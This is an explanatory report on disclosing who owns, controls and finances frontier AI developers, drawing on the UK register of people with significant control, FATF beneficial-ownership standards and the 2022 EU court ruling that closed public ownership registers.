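# Disclosing who controls frontier AI: lessons from ownership registers, state-aid databases and public contracts

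## What it means to own, control and finance an AI developer

Ownership disclosure means making companies report who owns and controls them. A company is a legal person that can hold a bank account, buy land and sign contracts in its own name, so outsiders may have no way to learn which people are behind it. Money launderers and corrupt officials have long exploited this, and governments wrote most of today's disclosure rules with them in mind. Over the past decade, governments have also begun to publish which firms receive subsidies and to ask bidders for public contracts who their owners are. The newest candidates for disclosure are frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

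When a firm has two founders and no investors, it is clear who owns it. A developer that has raised billions of dollars may have promised the largest claim on its profits to one party and the power to choose its directors to another, while depending on a third for its computers.

### Equity, votes, contracts and loans

Equity is a claim on any profits a company pays out and on whatever a sale leaves for shareholders. A vote is a say in the company's decisions, above all in electing the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. An ordinary share carries one unit of each, which is why people use the word "owner" for both. But a company can issue shares with ten votes or with none, and it can give an outside body the right to appoint directors regardless of how many shares that body holds. Investors also often negotiate vetoes, which let them block particular acts, such as a sale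 of the company, but not initiate them.

A developer can also raise money without giving up ownership. A bank can lend it money that must be repaid. A cloud company, which rents out computing power from its data centres, may pay partly in credits that the developer can spend only on that company's machines. A long supply contract can restrict a developer about as tightly as a large shareholder could.

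Suppose a developer called Larkmoor has 100 million shares. An investment company wholly owned by Ana Reyes holds 40 million of them, with one vote each. The founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each. Staff and small investors hold the other 50 million, with one vote each. Larkmoor also owes $2 billion to a cloud company that holds none of its shares.

| Holder | Equity | Votes | Rights under contract |
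|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes's investment company | 40% | 21% | None |
| The founder | 10% | 53% | None |
| Staff and small investors | 50% | 26% | None |
| The cloud company | 0% | 0% | Repayment of the loan, sole supply of computers, veto over a sale |

Reyes is by far the largest shareholder and would receive four times as much as the founder from a sale. But the founder holds 100 million of the 190 million votes, enough to elect the whole board even if every other shareholder voted against. The cloud company cannot choose any directors, but Larkmoor could hardly train its next model if the two companies fell out.

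Real contracts mix these elements too. In January 2025 staff of the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, published a study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on internal documents and press reports. According to the press reports, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. At least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions, and until 2024 Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, who could attend without voting. One contract in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before the model reached the partner's cloud. A list of shareholders would not show this restriction on the core of the developer's business.

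The developers had also promised to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. Anthropic, for example, had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's. The FTC staff called this circular spending. Cash goes out as an investment and comes back as revenue, so anyone who looked only at the size of the stake would overestimate how much the investor stood to lose.

### The beneficial owner

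A company's beneficial owner is the person at the end of its chain of ownership, as opposed to the legal owner, whose name is on the shares. The term comes from efforts to trace stolen money, in which investigators often get stuck at a company because its shares belong to a second company in another country, and that company's shares to a third.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money, sets the international standard on company ownership. More than 180 countries have endorsed the FATF (2012) recommendations. According to *For Whose Benefit?* (Keatinge and Moiseienko, 2024), the ownership rule was added in 2003 because criminals were increasingly using companies to disguise who controlled their proceeds. The FATF tightened the rule in 2012 and again in 2022. When its reviewers assessed how well countries stopped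 criminals from misusing companies, only 9% of countries met the required level.

The standard was already 13 years old when the Panama Papers made the subject famous. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and more than 100 media partners published stories from 11.5 million leaked files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for wealthy clients. Iceland's prime minister resigned within days. The ICIJ estimates that tax authorities have since recovered at least $1.3 billion as a direct result. *Panama Papers*, a ten-year retrospective by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, describes shell companies and stand-in directors as standard practice. Officials already knew about the problem, but a tax policy analyst told the ICIJ that reforms became politically possible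 only after the leak. In 2018 the European Union required its member states to open their ownership registers (official lists of companies' beneficial owners) to everyone. In 2021 the United States passed a law that obliged companies to name their owners to the Treasury, but both reforms have since been cut back.

FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines the beneficial owner as the natural person, meaning a human being, who "ultimately owns or controls" a company. The word "controls" extends the definition to people who hold shares with extra votes, can appoint most of the senior management, have made loans that can turn into voting shares, or exercise control through relatives or associates. So Reyes is a beneficial owner of Larkmoor because she owns 40% of it through her company, and the founder is one because of the votes.

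The cloud company is a harder case. Under the guidance, a bank will rarely count as controlling a company merely by lending to it, and neither will a minority investor with the right to appoint a single representative. But a right to veto investment decisions can be a sign of control over a partnership. A veto over a sale, combined with sole supply of computers, falls somewhere between these examples, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the people behind the cloud company belong in the filing.

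Some organisations have no owners. A foundation, such as the one in OpenAI's structure, has a board and a purpose but no shares, so the FATF tells countries to look instead for whoever can appoint or remove board members or direct the money. The definition is broader for a trust, in which one person hands over assets for another to manage on behalf of a third. *Beneficial Owner*, an entry in a financial regulator's rulebook, includes the person who gave the assets, the trustee who manages them, any protector who watches over the trustee, and the people who benefit.

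### Six questions that every disclosure rule answers

Open Ownership (2020), an organisation that has worked on ownership registers with more than 40 countries, sets out nine principles for a good disclosure system. Two laws can share the goal of transparency but differ in who must file, the threshold for filing, whether the ownership chain must end at a human being, who verifies the filings, who can see them, and the penalty for a false filing. These six points cover most of what is needed to compare one law with another.

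The company usually files ownership information, since it keeps the list of its own shareholders. But it may not know who owns or controls them, and a dishonest company will not report what it knows. The FATF therefore now asks countries to combine at least two sources, the company's own records and a register or something equally quick to consult. It also suggests that banks report any mismatch with what their customers have told them. For subsidies and public contracts, the public body that pays could also file.

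A threshold is the share of equity or votes at which a holder must appear in the filing. The FATF allows countries to set it anywhere up to 25%. With a threshold of 20%, a company with five equal shareholders must name all five, but a company with six equal shareholders need not name any. The result also depends on whether the percentage measures equity or votes. At Larkmoor, a 25% test identifies Reyes but not the founder if it measures equity alone, and the founder but not Reyes if it measures votes alone. A 5% test on equity identifies both, but no threshold, however low, identifies the cloud company.

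Some laws don't require ownership to be traced back to a human being. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of a rule that takes effect in January 2027, requires disclosure of the "persons or entities" with 5% or more of a privately held developer, so naming Reyes's investment company could be enough. The FATF accepts only human beings as owners, but if a search finds none, it has the filer record a senior manager instead, so the filing still doesn't identify an owner. Stakes held by a government have no private individual at the end of the ownership chain, so Open Ownership recommends that laws require companies to report state holdings explicitly.

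Verifying a filing means checking both identity and status. The identity check establishes that the person named exists and is who they claim to be, and a passport is usually enough. The status check establishes that this person really is the owner and does not take orders from someone whose name is missing. This takes far more work. It may mean reading shareholder registers, board resolutions and powers of attorney, and even those will not reveal a private understanding between friends. Keatinge and Moiseienko conclude that the state, or regulated professionals such as notaries and company-formation agents, must do the verification, and that relying on companies to report themselves is ineffectual, especially without real penalties. Their evidence comes from a review of documents, and from 43 interviews and two focus groups with experts mostly from Britain, the United States and Britain's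 offshore territories. It is informed opinion from people who submit or use the data, and it does not measure how many filings are false.

Access to an ownership register may be limited to the police and tax authorities, extended to banks that must check their customers and people who can show a good reason, or open to anyone. The FATF requires access for the authorities, including those that award public contracts, and lets each country decide whether to give the public access. Open Ownership's *Effective access to beneficial ownership information* adds that what people can see and how they can use it matter just as much. A register that is legally open may still charge a fee, require identification and release records one at a time. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that such obstacles were already widespread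 in Europe when registers there were still open to everyone. Outside readers can catch errors that officials miss, although the FATF warns that public access alone will not make the data accurate.

Open Ownership argues that penalties for false filings should go beyond fines and be able to reach the person who signs the declaration, the beneficial owner and the company's officers, as well as the company. Who bears the penalty may matter more than its size, because a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, and the person who hid behind the company may never be affected.

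### The interests on each side

Owners have a claim to privacy, and some fear for their safety. In the case that led the EU's highest court to end open access to ownership registers in 2022, a business owner argued that publication put people like him at risk of kidnapping. Transparency International EU calls this overstated, since a register shows neither a person's net worth nor a company's assets, and owners can usually give a work address. That reply is fair for most companies but weaker for a developer whose valuation has been reported in the press, because readers can combine the valuation with the register to work out what an owner's stake is worth. A 10% stake in a $100 billion company, for example, is worth $10 billion.

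Trade secrets are more likely to be found in contracts than in the names of owners. A rival would benefit from knowing what a developer pays for computing power or when a partner's exclusive rights expire. The FTC staff obtained such terms from the companies but blacked out much of the detail in the published study, so the public knows that "at least one" partnership contained a given right and often cannot tell which.

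But some people need to know whom to hold responsible. An official who decides on subsidies may secretly own a company that applies for one. In 2018 Czech anti-corruption campaigners used Slovakia's public register to link their prime minister to a large agricultural business. A government that relies on a developer's models has reason to ask whether a foreign state holds a stake in that developer or a veto over its decisions. Investors, lenders and customers want to know whose interests a company serves before they commit money to it.

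Not all of these interests require publication. A security agency can use a confidential filing, provided somebody has verified it. Investors need public information because they cannot price a risk that only an agency knows about. Journalists need it too, because they cannot safely rely on a government to find its own conflicts of interest.

### Why people want the answer for frontier AI

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue for disclosure on market grounds. The leading AI companies were private when they wrote, yet their decisions moved the prices of listed companies, and outsiders could not tell how much borrowing and how many circular deals were behind the boom in AI investment. The two run a project that campaigns for AI disclosure, but the FTC study supports their point about circular deals. Outsiders learned how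 some of these partnerships worked only because the agency demanded documents.

Dorna Moini begins *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* by pointing out that more than a million organisations depend on OpenAI's technology. Moini also gives the best objection to special disclosure rules, which is that large private companies are normal. Cargill and Mars publish little, the country is fine, and forcing a company to open its books merely because it grew would set a bad precedent. The reply is that frontier models are becoming infrastructure for the rest of the economy much faster than the products of any comparable private company have before. Whether that justifies special treatment depends on how easily customers could switch to a competitor's model, which Moini does not examine.

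Both arguments are mostly about accounts and contracts, so a list of large shareholders would not address either. A 2026 commentary in Fortune deals more directly with control. It warns that OpenAI's duty to a charitable purpose will eventually conflict with the pursuit of shareholder value, that ordinary investors will bear the cost, and that they should demand disclosure of the conflicts of interest before they buy. To judge that risk, an investor would need to know who appoints the directors, who can remove them, and what duties they owe and to whom. A person can have the power to appoint and remove directors without owning any shares.

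## The United Kingdom's public register of company owners

From 6 April 2016, most British companies had to keep a record of their "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners. The term includes anyone who can appoint or remove most of a company's directors, even if that person holds no shares. From 30 June 2016, companies also had to send the names to Companies House, the agency that registers companies, which publishes them free of charge. For about nine years, until November 2025, the register was open to the public but nobody had to prove their identity to appear on it.

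### Who has to appear

According to *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), the government's guidance for companies, a person must appear if they meet any one of five conditions:

1. holding more than 25% of the shares;
2. holding more than 25% of the votes;
3. having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the directors;
4. having, or actually exercising, "significant influence or control" in some other way;
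5. having such influence or control over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other conditions.

A holder of exactly 25% does not meet the threshold. A company with four equal shareholders who act independently can therefore have no registrable owner, although it must still file a statement saying so. If the four agree to vote together, each counts as holding all the shares, and all four must be listed on the register.

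At Larkmoor, the imaginary developer from the previous section, both Reyes and the founder would have to appear on the register, but the public would not see their exact stakes. Companies report holdings in bands, such as more than 25% but not more than 50%. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* points out that analysts cannot tell from these bands exactly how two owners' stakes compare.

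The cloud company's position depends on the meaning of "significant influence or control", which ministers defined in *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026). Someone who can decide alone on the business plan or the choice of chief executive normally has it. So does a founder who has hardly any shares left but whose advice the majority shareholders almost always follow when they vote. A veto over the business plan points towards control, but a veto that only protects a minority investor, such as one over winding up the company, usually does not.

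Suppliers, customers and lenders do not qualify through that relationship alone, which would probably keep the cloud company off the register. But the exception does not apply if the relationship differs materially from an ordinary one, or if it is one of several ways the same party can exert influence. A lender that is also the only supplier of computers and can block a sale might fall outside the exception. Larkmoor would have to make this judgement itself, and readers of the register would see only the result.

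Some companies do not have to file. Companies with voting shares on the main British and European stock markets, or on certain exchanges in the United States, Switzerland, Japan and Israel, follow other disclosure rules instead. In Britain, those rules apply to holdings from 3% of the votes. Foreign companies that operate in Britain through a branch are also exempt, so an overseas AI developer with only a branch in London does not have to file.

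### Chains of companies

Suppose Reyes's investment company is British. Larkmoor then names only that company, and a reader finds Reyes by opening the investment company's own entry. Each company reports only the first link in the ownership chain above it that must itself file its owners or that trades on a recognised exchange. This avoids filing the same person many times, but a reader can follow the chain only if every company along it has filed honestly.

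A company in the British Virgin Islands would normally fall outside that rule, so Larkmoor could not name it. Larkmoor would have to look through it to whoever holds a majority stake, which generally means most of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or dominant influence. If that holder were another offshore company, Larkmoor would have to look through that one too. Reyes owns all of her investment company, so she would appear on the register. But if three unconnected investors each owned a third of it, and none dominated the others, Larkmoor would have nobody to name for 40% of its shares.

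The law treats a state body much like an individual, so a government that owns more than 25% of a company must appear on the register by name.

Shares that a nominee holds on someone else's behalf count as belonging to that person. Companies must take reasonable steps to find out who that person is. They should read shareholder agreements, look for relatives who always vote the same way, and send formal questions to shareholders or their advisers. Anyone who ignores such a question for a month without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the company can eventually freeze the shares of a holder who doesn't reply. These measures are much less effective against a nominee who replies promptly but lies.

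### Trustees appear, most beneficiaries do not

A trust is not a legal person in Britain, so it cannot appear on the register, and its trustees appear instead. According to Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, trustees who are individuals each count as owning the trust's whole stake. A British company acting as trustee appears under its own name, but an offshore one has to be looked through to find who controls it, as with any other offshore company.

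Trust beneficiaries usually stay off the register. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government (2026) confirmed that a company must report a beneficiary only if that person has, or uses, significant influence or control over the trust's activities. The power to dismiss trustees or to direct the trust's payments would be enough. Someone who receives all the income from a trust's 40% stake but leaves every decision to the trustees does not have to be listed. The financial regulator's broader definition, quoted in the previous section, would include them.

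Most British trusts must record their beneficiaries with the tax authority, on a separate list called the Trust Registration Service. Outsiders who apply to see an entry must show a legitimate interest. The committee had asked whether trustees should report beneficiaries to Companies House as well. The UK Government did not commit to this and pointed to a wider review of asset ownership under Baroness Hodge.

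### What unverified filing produced

Ministers expected the public to do much of the checking. The law firm Osborne Clarke quotes a government consultation that relied on "many eyes viewing the data" to find errors. Within six months, Companies House was following up several reports from the public of inaccurate entries, according to Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register*.

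In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists carried out the first large analysis, examining the whole register. Two years after the register opened, 87% of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one owner, with an average of 1.13 owners per company. Most British companies are small and simple, and filing was easy for them. But thousands of others had made highly suspicious entries or had not complied.

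A year later, Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* reported that 336,224 companies had declared that they had no owner. That is lawful where nobody passes 25%, and the number of false declarations is unknown. The 6,711 companies whose owner controlled more than 100 companies were more suspicious, because few people really own that many. Global Witness suspected that these owners were nominees.

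Transparency International UK's *Slow evolution Companies House reform* counted 65,000 firms that had named an offshore company as their owner. In most cases the rules forbid this, because the filer should have named the person behind that company. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) mapped the owners of 4.2 million active companies from an August 2021 copy of the data, after deleting 282 impossible entries in which a company was listed as its own owner. The design of the forms also contributed to the problems, and Open Ownership criticises one that asked people to type in their nationality.

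The scale of false filings became clearer after March 2024, when Companies House gained powers to question and remove them. Over the next year it removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications, according to its report *Then and now* (2025). During 2024 it struck off 965 companies in an operation against clones of restaurant businesses. These totals include false addresses and directors as well as false owners, so they do not show how often ownership information is wrong. Nobody has published that error rate, because calculating it would require knowing the true owners of a large sample of companies.

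### Costs and uses

The government reviewed the register in 2019. Parallel Parliament's *People with Significant Control* (2019) reports the minister's conclusion that the register was meeting its objectives and that costs to business were proportionate and in line with the original estimates. The review drew on a survey of 500 businesses and interviews with 30 outside organisations and two Companies House staff. Gateley's *Government review of PSC regime* reports that 92% of the businesses had registered their owners. The figure is self-reported, and firms that evade a legal duty seldom volunteer for surveys about it.

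Users told the same researchers that they relied on the register for background checks on customers and partners, but they also reported inaccurate data. The Cabinet Office's *Review of the implementation of the PSC Register* records their requests for better validation. The minister accepted that the register's reliability needed to improve and left this to a wider reform of Companies House, which Parliament did not pass until 2023.

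Despite these faults, people used the data heavily. *The Value of Corporate Transparency in Tackling Crime* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that Companies House information was worth £1,800 to £3,100 a year to each user, and £1 billion to £3 billion in total. Those figures also cover information on accounts and directors, so only part of the value comes from the ownership register. Investigations are better evidence of the ownership data's usefulness. According to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers*, the data helped investigators of the Beirut explosion connect British companies to companies in other countries. Investigators also used the register to link individuals to assets in Britain in the case of Zamira Hajiyeva, the wife of a jailed Azerbaijani banker.

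### Compulsory identity checks

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to demand proof of identity, and the requirement for directors and owners to verify theirs took effect on 18 November 2025. They do this once, either online through the government's login service or through an authorised corporate service provider, an intermediary that can vouch for its clients. Each person receives a personal code to attach to their roles, and their public entry shows them as verified. Existing directors had to supply the code with their company's next annual confirmation statement, which confirms that its details are up to date. Owners who are not directors had a deadline tied to their month of birth.

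The scheme does not yet apply to companies that appear as owners. People who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest, according to *Companies House* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

After a year, around 90% of live companies had complied and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to its announcement *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The process had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual statement and 11.4% were "on a route towards compliance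 or enforcement". The second group includes both companies that are about to comply and companies that may never do so.

In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, the software firm Shareflo counted 38,996 companies whose confirmation statements were still overdue in mid-September 2026 and which had not been similarly late a year earlier. In 33,675 of them, at least one director showed no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo suggests that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. That is possible, but some may have abandoned a dormant business or ignored the letters sent to them.

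*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) examines how companies and individuals reacted when verification became a legal requirement, which companies put it off, and who carried out the checks. Once the requirement was binding, the verification rate rose by 46.2 percentage points among owners who are also directors, and by 12.8 to 53.0 points among directors. The legal deadline led many people to verify their identity, after nine years in which anyone could file a false name at almost no cost.

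It also gave companies a reason to delay. Existing directors had to verify their identities when their company filed its annual statement, so a company due to file in December 2025 could put off verification for about a year by filing in early November instead. Companies were between 5.4 and 12.6 percentage points more likely to use this loophole. Bomare and colleagues found it more common among some kinds of company than others, and they recommend that Companies House treat early filing as a warning sign when choosing whom to investigate. Early filing is a useful but weak signal, since an accountant with 200 clients might file early just to avoid a rush.

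Their finding on intermediaries is more worrying. The researchers gave each authorised provider a risk score and looked at whose identities it had verified. The riskiest tenth of providers carried out 40.7% of all delegated checks on owners based abroad, a disproportionate share, especially compared with their share of checks on owners based in Britain. The providers that most need supervision are therefore disproportionately verifying the people whom British authorities would find hardest to question, although a high score does not show that any particular check was wrong.

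### A verified person who is not the owner

Suppose Reyes wants her name off Larkmoor's entry. She transfers her 40% to a cousin, who privately agrees to vote as she says and pass on any profit. The cousin uses a genuine passport to verify their identity and appears on the public register as a verified owner. The identity check worked, but the entry is false because nobody carried out the status check. The government's risk guidance, *Risks common to Trust or Company Service Providers*, warns that criminals can use nominee services to hide a company's owners in this way.

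Identity checks also can't help when a company falsely declares that it has no owner, because there is nobody to verify. *Beneficial Ownership* (2023), published by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, notes that governments can require an independent third party to confirm that the people named control the entity, and that some do so only for riskier companies to keep costs down. Bomare and colleagues more modestly recommend that Companies House watch for suspicious ownership patterns that a passport check would not reveal. An obvious first check would be for owners with 100 companies.

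Identity checks still do some good here, because they make it harder to invent a person or steal a name, and the cousin is now a real, traceable individual with something to lose. The threat of punishment is weaker for people abroad. Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, argues that foreign directors are likely to ignore fines and that prosecuting them is not feasible in practice. The first British prosecutions over verification began only in September 2026, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

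### Personal safety and national security

The public entry shows an owner's name, nationality, country of residence, and month and year of birth. It leaves out the day of birth, and also the home address unless the owner has used it for official post. Owners can apply to have the whole entry hidden if they face a serious risk of violence or intimidation, but not just because they are rich or dislike attention. The police and the tax authority can still see a hidden entry, and in some circumstances a bank checking its customer may too.

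These protections depend on the security of the agency's computer systems. In March 2026, *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) described a serious security failure at Companies House. Closing the register to the public would not have prevented it.

The case for the register has recently moved towards defence. In *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI in October 2026, Matthew McGlynn argues that appeals to integrity no longer persuade governments preoccupied with Russia and China, and that ownership data should be treated as a national security capability. The Nordic and Baltic governments that restrict Russian purchases of property near sensitive sites must first know who owns what. McGlynn's best example is China's foreign exchange authority, which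 bought stakes in European gas, fibre-optic and renewable energy businesses through seven companies in the British Virgin Islands and 28 in Luxembourg.

The example supports ownership tracing more than it supports Britain's register. If such a structure held more than a quarter of a British energy company's shares, the company would in principle have to look through both layers and name the Chinese state. If the stake were 20%, the Chinese state would probably not appear in the register at all. Security services do not need the register to be public, so the security argument supports verification and lower thresholds more strongly than public access.

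Open access did less than ministers hoped in its first eight years because the outsiders who spotted bad entries could not make anyone correct them. According to Companies House, mistakes could stay on the register for long periods, and challenges often needed an outside complaint or a lengthy legal process. Outsiders were also good at detecting only entries that broke a rule a computer can test, such as a company that owned itself or named an offshore firm where a person should have been. A plausible false name, such as that of Reyes's cousin, breaks no visible rule. Finding it requires the power to demand the private agreement, and journalists and volunteers do not have that power.

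## The 2022 court ruling that closed Europe's public registers

In 2018, two years after Britain opened its register, the European Union required member states to open theirs to the public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down that requirement. The judges objected to how an open register affects people whose entries are accurate. False entries, the main problem in Britain, hardly came up in the case.

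### What the 2018 directive changed

The EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, which member states had to write into their own law, required each of them to have a central ownership register. Public authorities had unrestricted access, banks could consult the register when checking a customer, and anyone else had to "demonstrate a legitimate interest". The 2018 directive dropped that requirement and opened the registers to "any member of the general public".

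DLA Piper's *A blow to corporate transparency but a win for privacy* (2022), a law firm's note, quotes the old and new wording. Under both, anyone with access to a register could see at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake. The reform mostly changed who had access. It also let governments publish more than this minimum. Luxembourg added the owner's full date and place of birth, but let only the authorities see home addresses and identity numbers.

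The Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) opens by quoting the lawmakers' reasons for public access. Journalists and campaigners would examine the data, criminals would fear for their reputations, and foreign investigators would get answers faster. Investors might also trust the markets more, but the lawmakers called this "a positive side effect and not the purpose". The purpose was to fight dirty money, and the judges later assessed public access against it.

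In exceptional circumstances, a member state could hide an owner's entry if publication would expose the owner to a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping, blackmail, extortion, harassment, violence or intimidation, or if the owner was a child. Officials had to examine each request for an exemption in detail, and owners could appeal. Governments could also make readers register online and pay a fee that covered costs.

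### The two applicants

Both cases began with Luxembourg Business Registers, which runs the country's ownership register. The first concerned a businessman called WM in the court papers. He was the beneficial owner of a property company and 35 other companies, according to Pitruzzella (2022), in *Ģenerāladvokāta Džovanni Pitrucellas [Giovanni Pitruzzella] secinājumi*, the Court adviser's opinion on the case. All 36 companies asked the register to hide his details from the public. WM said he often had to travel to countries with unstable governments and high crime, where he might be kidnapped, attacked or killed, and that the danger grew if criminals could look up which companies were his.

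The register refused every request, saying that WM had shown neither exceptional circumstances nor any of the risks listed in the law. It added that the press had often mentioned his role in these companies and that a simple internet search would reveal it. If his role was already widely known, hiding the entry would do little to protect him, and the public would learn little from its publication.

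Sovim, a Luxembourg company, asked for the same restriction on behalf of its owner and was also refused in February 2020. It mainly argued that the directive existed to identify the owners of companies used for money laundering, and that nobody had shown how letting anyone read the register, without any check on the reader, would help. It argued only as a fallback that its owner was at risk.

WM and Sovim both went to the Luxembourg District Court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. In WM's case it asked what "exceptional circumstances" and "disproportionate risk" mean, and whether an owner can still get an exemption when the facts are easy to find elsewhere. In Sovim's case it asked whether the 2018 rule was valid. Under Luxembourg law, an entry stays hidden from the public while an application or an appeal is pending, so neither lost much by waiting.

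### The adviser's milder view

Giovanni Pitruzzella was the Advocate General, a member of the Court who publishes an independent opinion that the judges need not follow. Zigo (2023), in the case note *CJEU*, sets out his reasoning. Pitruzzella accepted that publication interfered with owners' privacy, but in paragraph 104 of his opinion he called the interference moderate because the data were few, not very sensitive, and did not reveal intimate details of anyone's life. He would have viewed an exact home address differently. He also thought, at paragraph 48, that transparency could apply to private businesses when their activity affects the fundamental interests of society.

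Pitruzzella would therefore have kept the registers open, with changes to the rules. He wanted to strike out the words "at least", which allowed governments to publish more than the directive listed. At paragraph 208 he added that the bodies running the registers should know who was reading them, and should be able to tell owners who had looked when the owners' rights required it. Zigo notes that Germany, Spain and Austria already made readers register, while Denmark, Romania and Slovakia let anyone read anonymously. The press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union announced the opinion in *Prévention du blanchiment de capitaux et protection de la vie privée* (2022) as confirming that public access was valid. Ten months later the judges ruled that it was invalid.

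### The judgment step by step

The Court of Justice of the European Union based its judgment, *Domstolens dom* (2022, Swedish text), on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. The Charter protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. A law may limit either right if it sets out the limit clearly, leaves the core of the right intact, serves a recognised public aim and is proportionate.

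The court found that publishing the register interferes with the private life of the people it identifies, even when the information concerns their business (paragraph 38). Giving personal data to third parties always counts as an interference, even if the data are not sensitive and no one suffers from it (paragraph 39).

The Court disagreed with its adviser, Pitruzzella, about how serious the interference was. He had looked at how intimate each fact was, while the judges looked at how widely the facts could spread. By that measure, even a name and a percentage can amount to a serious interference. Readers can use the entries to build a profile of an owner's wealth and of the industries, countries and companies they have invested in (paragraph 41). Anybody can do this, including people whose interest has nothing to do with money laundering, and the internet makes it easier (paragraph 42).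 Once the data are public, people can store them and pass them on, and the owner may find it impossible to defend against misuse (paragraph 43).

The Court found that the directive was clear enough to count as law and that it left the core of both rights intact. It also accepted that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing is important enough to justify even a serious interference with those rights (paragraph 59). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had also relied on transparency as a value in itself, but the Court rejected this argument. The EU's principle of transparency makes public bodies answerable to citizens, including for how they spend public money. Private owners of private companies have no such link to public institutions, so the principle cannot justify publishing their names (paragraphs 61 and 62). Any future law on disclosing private owners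 would need a more specific purpose than transparency.

The judges agreed that an open register helps to create an environment less attractive to criminals (paragraph 67). But public access also had to be necessary, meaning that no milder measure could reasonably achieve the aim as effectively (paragraph 66). The 2015 rule, which required readers to show a legitimate interest, was an obvious milder measure.

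The Commission, which drafts EU laws, explained that member states had never agreed on what a legitimate interest was, and that this had caused practical problems. It told the Court at the hearing that it had considered writing a common definition but had given up because any definition would be hard to apply and might lead to arbitrary decisions. The Court replied that difficulty in defining who should have access does not justify giving access to everyone (paragraph 72).

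The court then turned to the watchdogs that the lawmakers had mentioned. In paragraph 74 (translated from the Swedish), it held that the media and civil society organisations connected with fighting money laundering "have a legitimate interest in gaining access to information on beneficial owners". The court also recognised this interest for people who want to know whom they may be about to do business with. If the milder rule already gives these groups access, opening the registers to the general public adds little that is strictly necessary to fight crime.

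This is the weakest part of the judgment. The test in paragraph 66 requires the milder measure to work about as well as public access, and the Commission's evidence of practical problems suggested that it had not. A legal right to the data is less useful to a journalist than an open website if officials don't know how to grant access. The Court treated these problems as a matter of drafting. In the Court's defence, the EU's lawmakers had the burden of proving necessity, and they had never tried the obvious fix of drafting the rule more clearly.

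The Court also weighed harm against benefit, since even a necessary measure can do too much harm. Fighting money laundering is primarily a job for public authorities and banks, which already had access (paragraphs 83 and 84). The Court found that public access was a "considerably more serious" interference than the 2015 rule and that its extra benefits did not make up for this (paragraph 85, in the English wording quoted by the Law Society of Ireland's *Landmark CJEU case finds beneficial-ownership rules invalid*).

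The Court found the safeguards inadequate. Like Pitruzzella, the judges were troubled by the words "at least", because the directive did not make clear exactly which data the public might see (paragraph 82). This is in some tension with the Court's earlier discussion of whether the core of the rights was safe, where it was reassured that only data relevant to the directive's purpose could appear (paragraph 51). Online registration and the exemption for people at risk did not save the rule either, because both were optional for member states (paragraph 86).

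The Commission also cited an earlier case on the publication of directors' names under company law. The Court called it irrelevant because those rules have a different purpose and cover different data (paragraph 87). The ruling therefore leaves the names of people who legally represent a company public. The judges struck down only the public's right to look up a company's owners. Companies must still identify their owners and report them to a central register, as DLA Piper points out.

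### What closed, and who objected

Luxembourg's register suspended public access at once, according to Lexgo's *When transparency clashes with fundamental rights*, and registers in several other countries followed. The Dutch register was shut by the day after the ruling. The law firm Elvinger Hoss reported that Luxembourg's closure also cut off lawyers, accountants and others with a legal duty to check their customers, because they had been using the public website. The judgment had left their rights untouched. Luxembourg later restored their access, and on 6 December its justice ministry announced that journalists with a legitimate interest could apply through the Press Council.

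Critics responded quickly. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, complained in Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* that the Court had ignored a decade of lessons from leaks such as the Panama Papers. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a ‘setback’ in fight against crime* (2022) said the judges seemed to have paid little attention to how public registers help media and campaigners investigate money laundering.

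The European Federation of Journalists' *EU Court of Justice decision to "invalidate" transparency in beneficial ownership* credits Luxembourg's public register with making the OpenLux investigation possible. For that investigation, published in February 2021, the French newspaper Le Monde and its partners collected the register's entries in bulk and searched them for names. They found wealthy foreigners behind thousands of companies that did little or no business in Luxembourg, and some people whom prosecutors were investigating.

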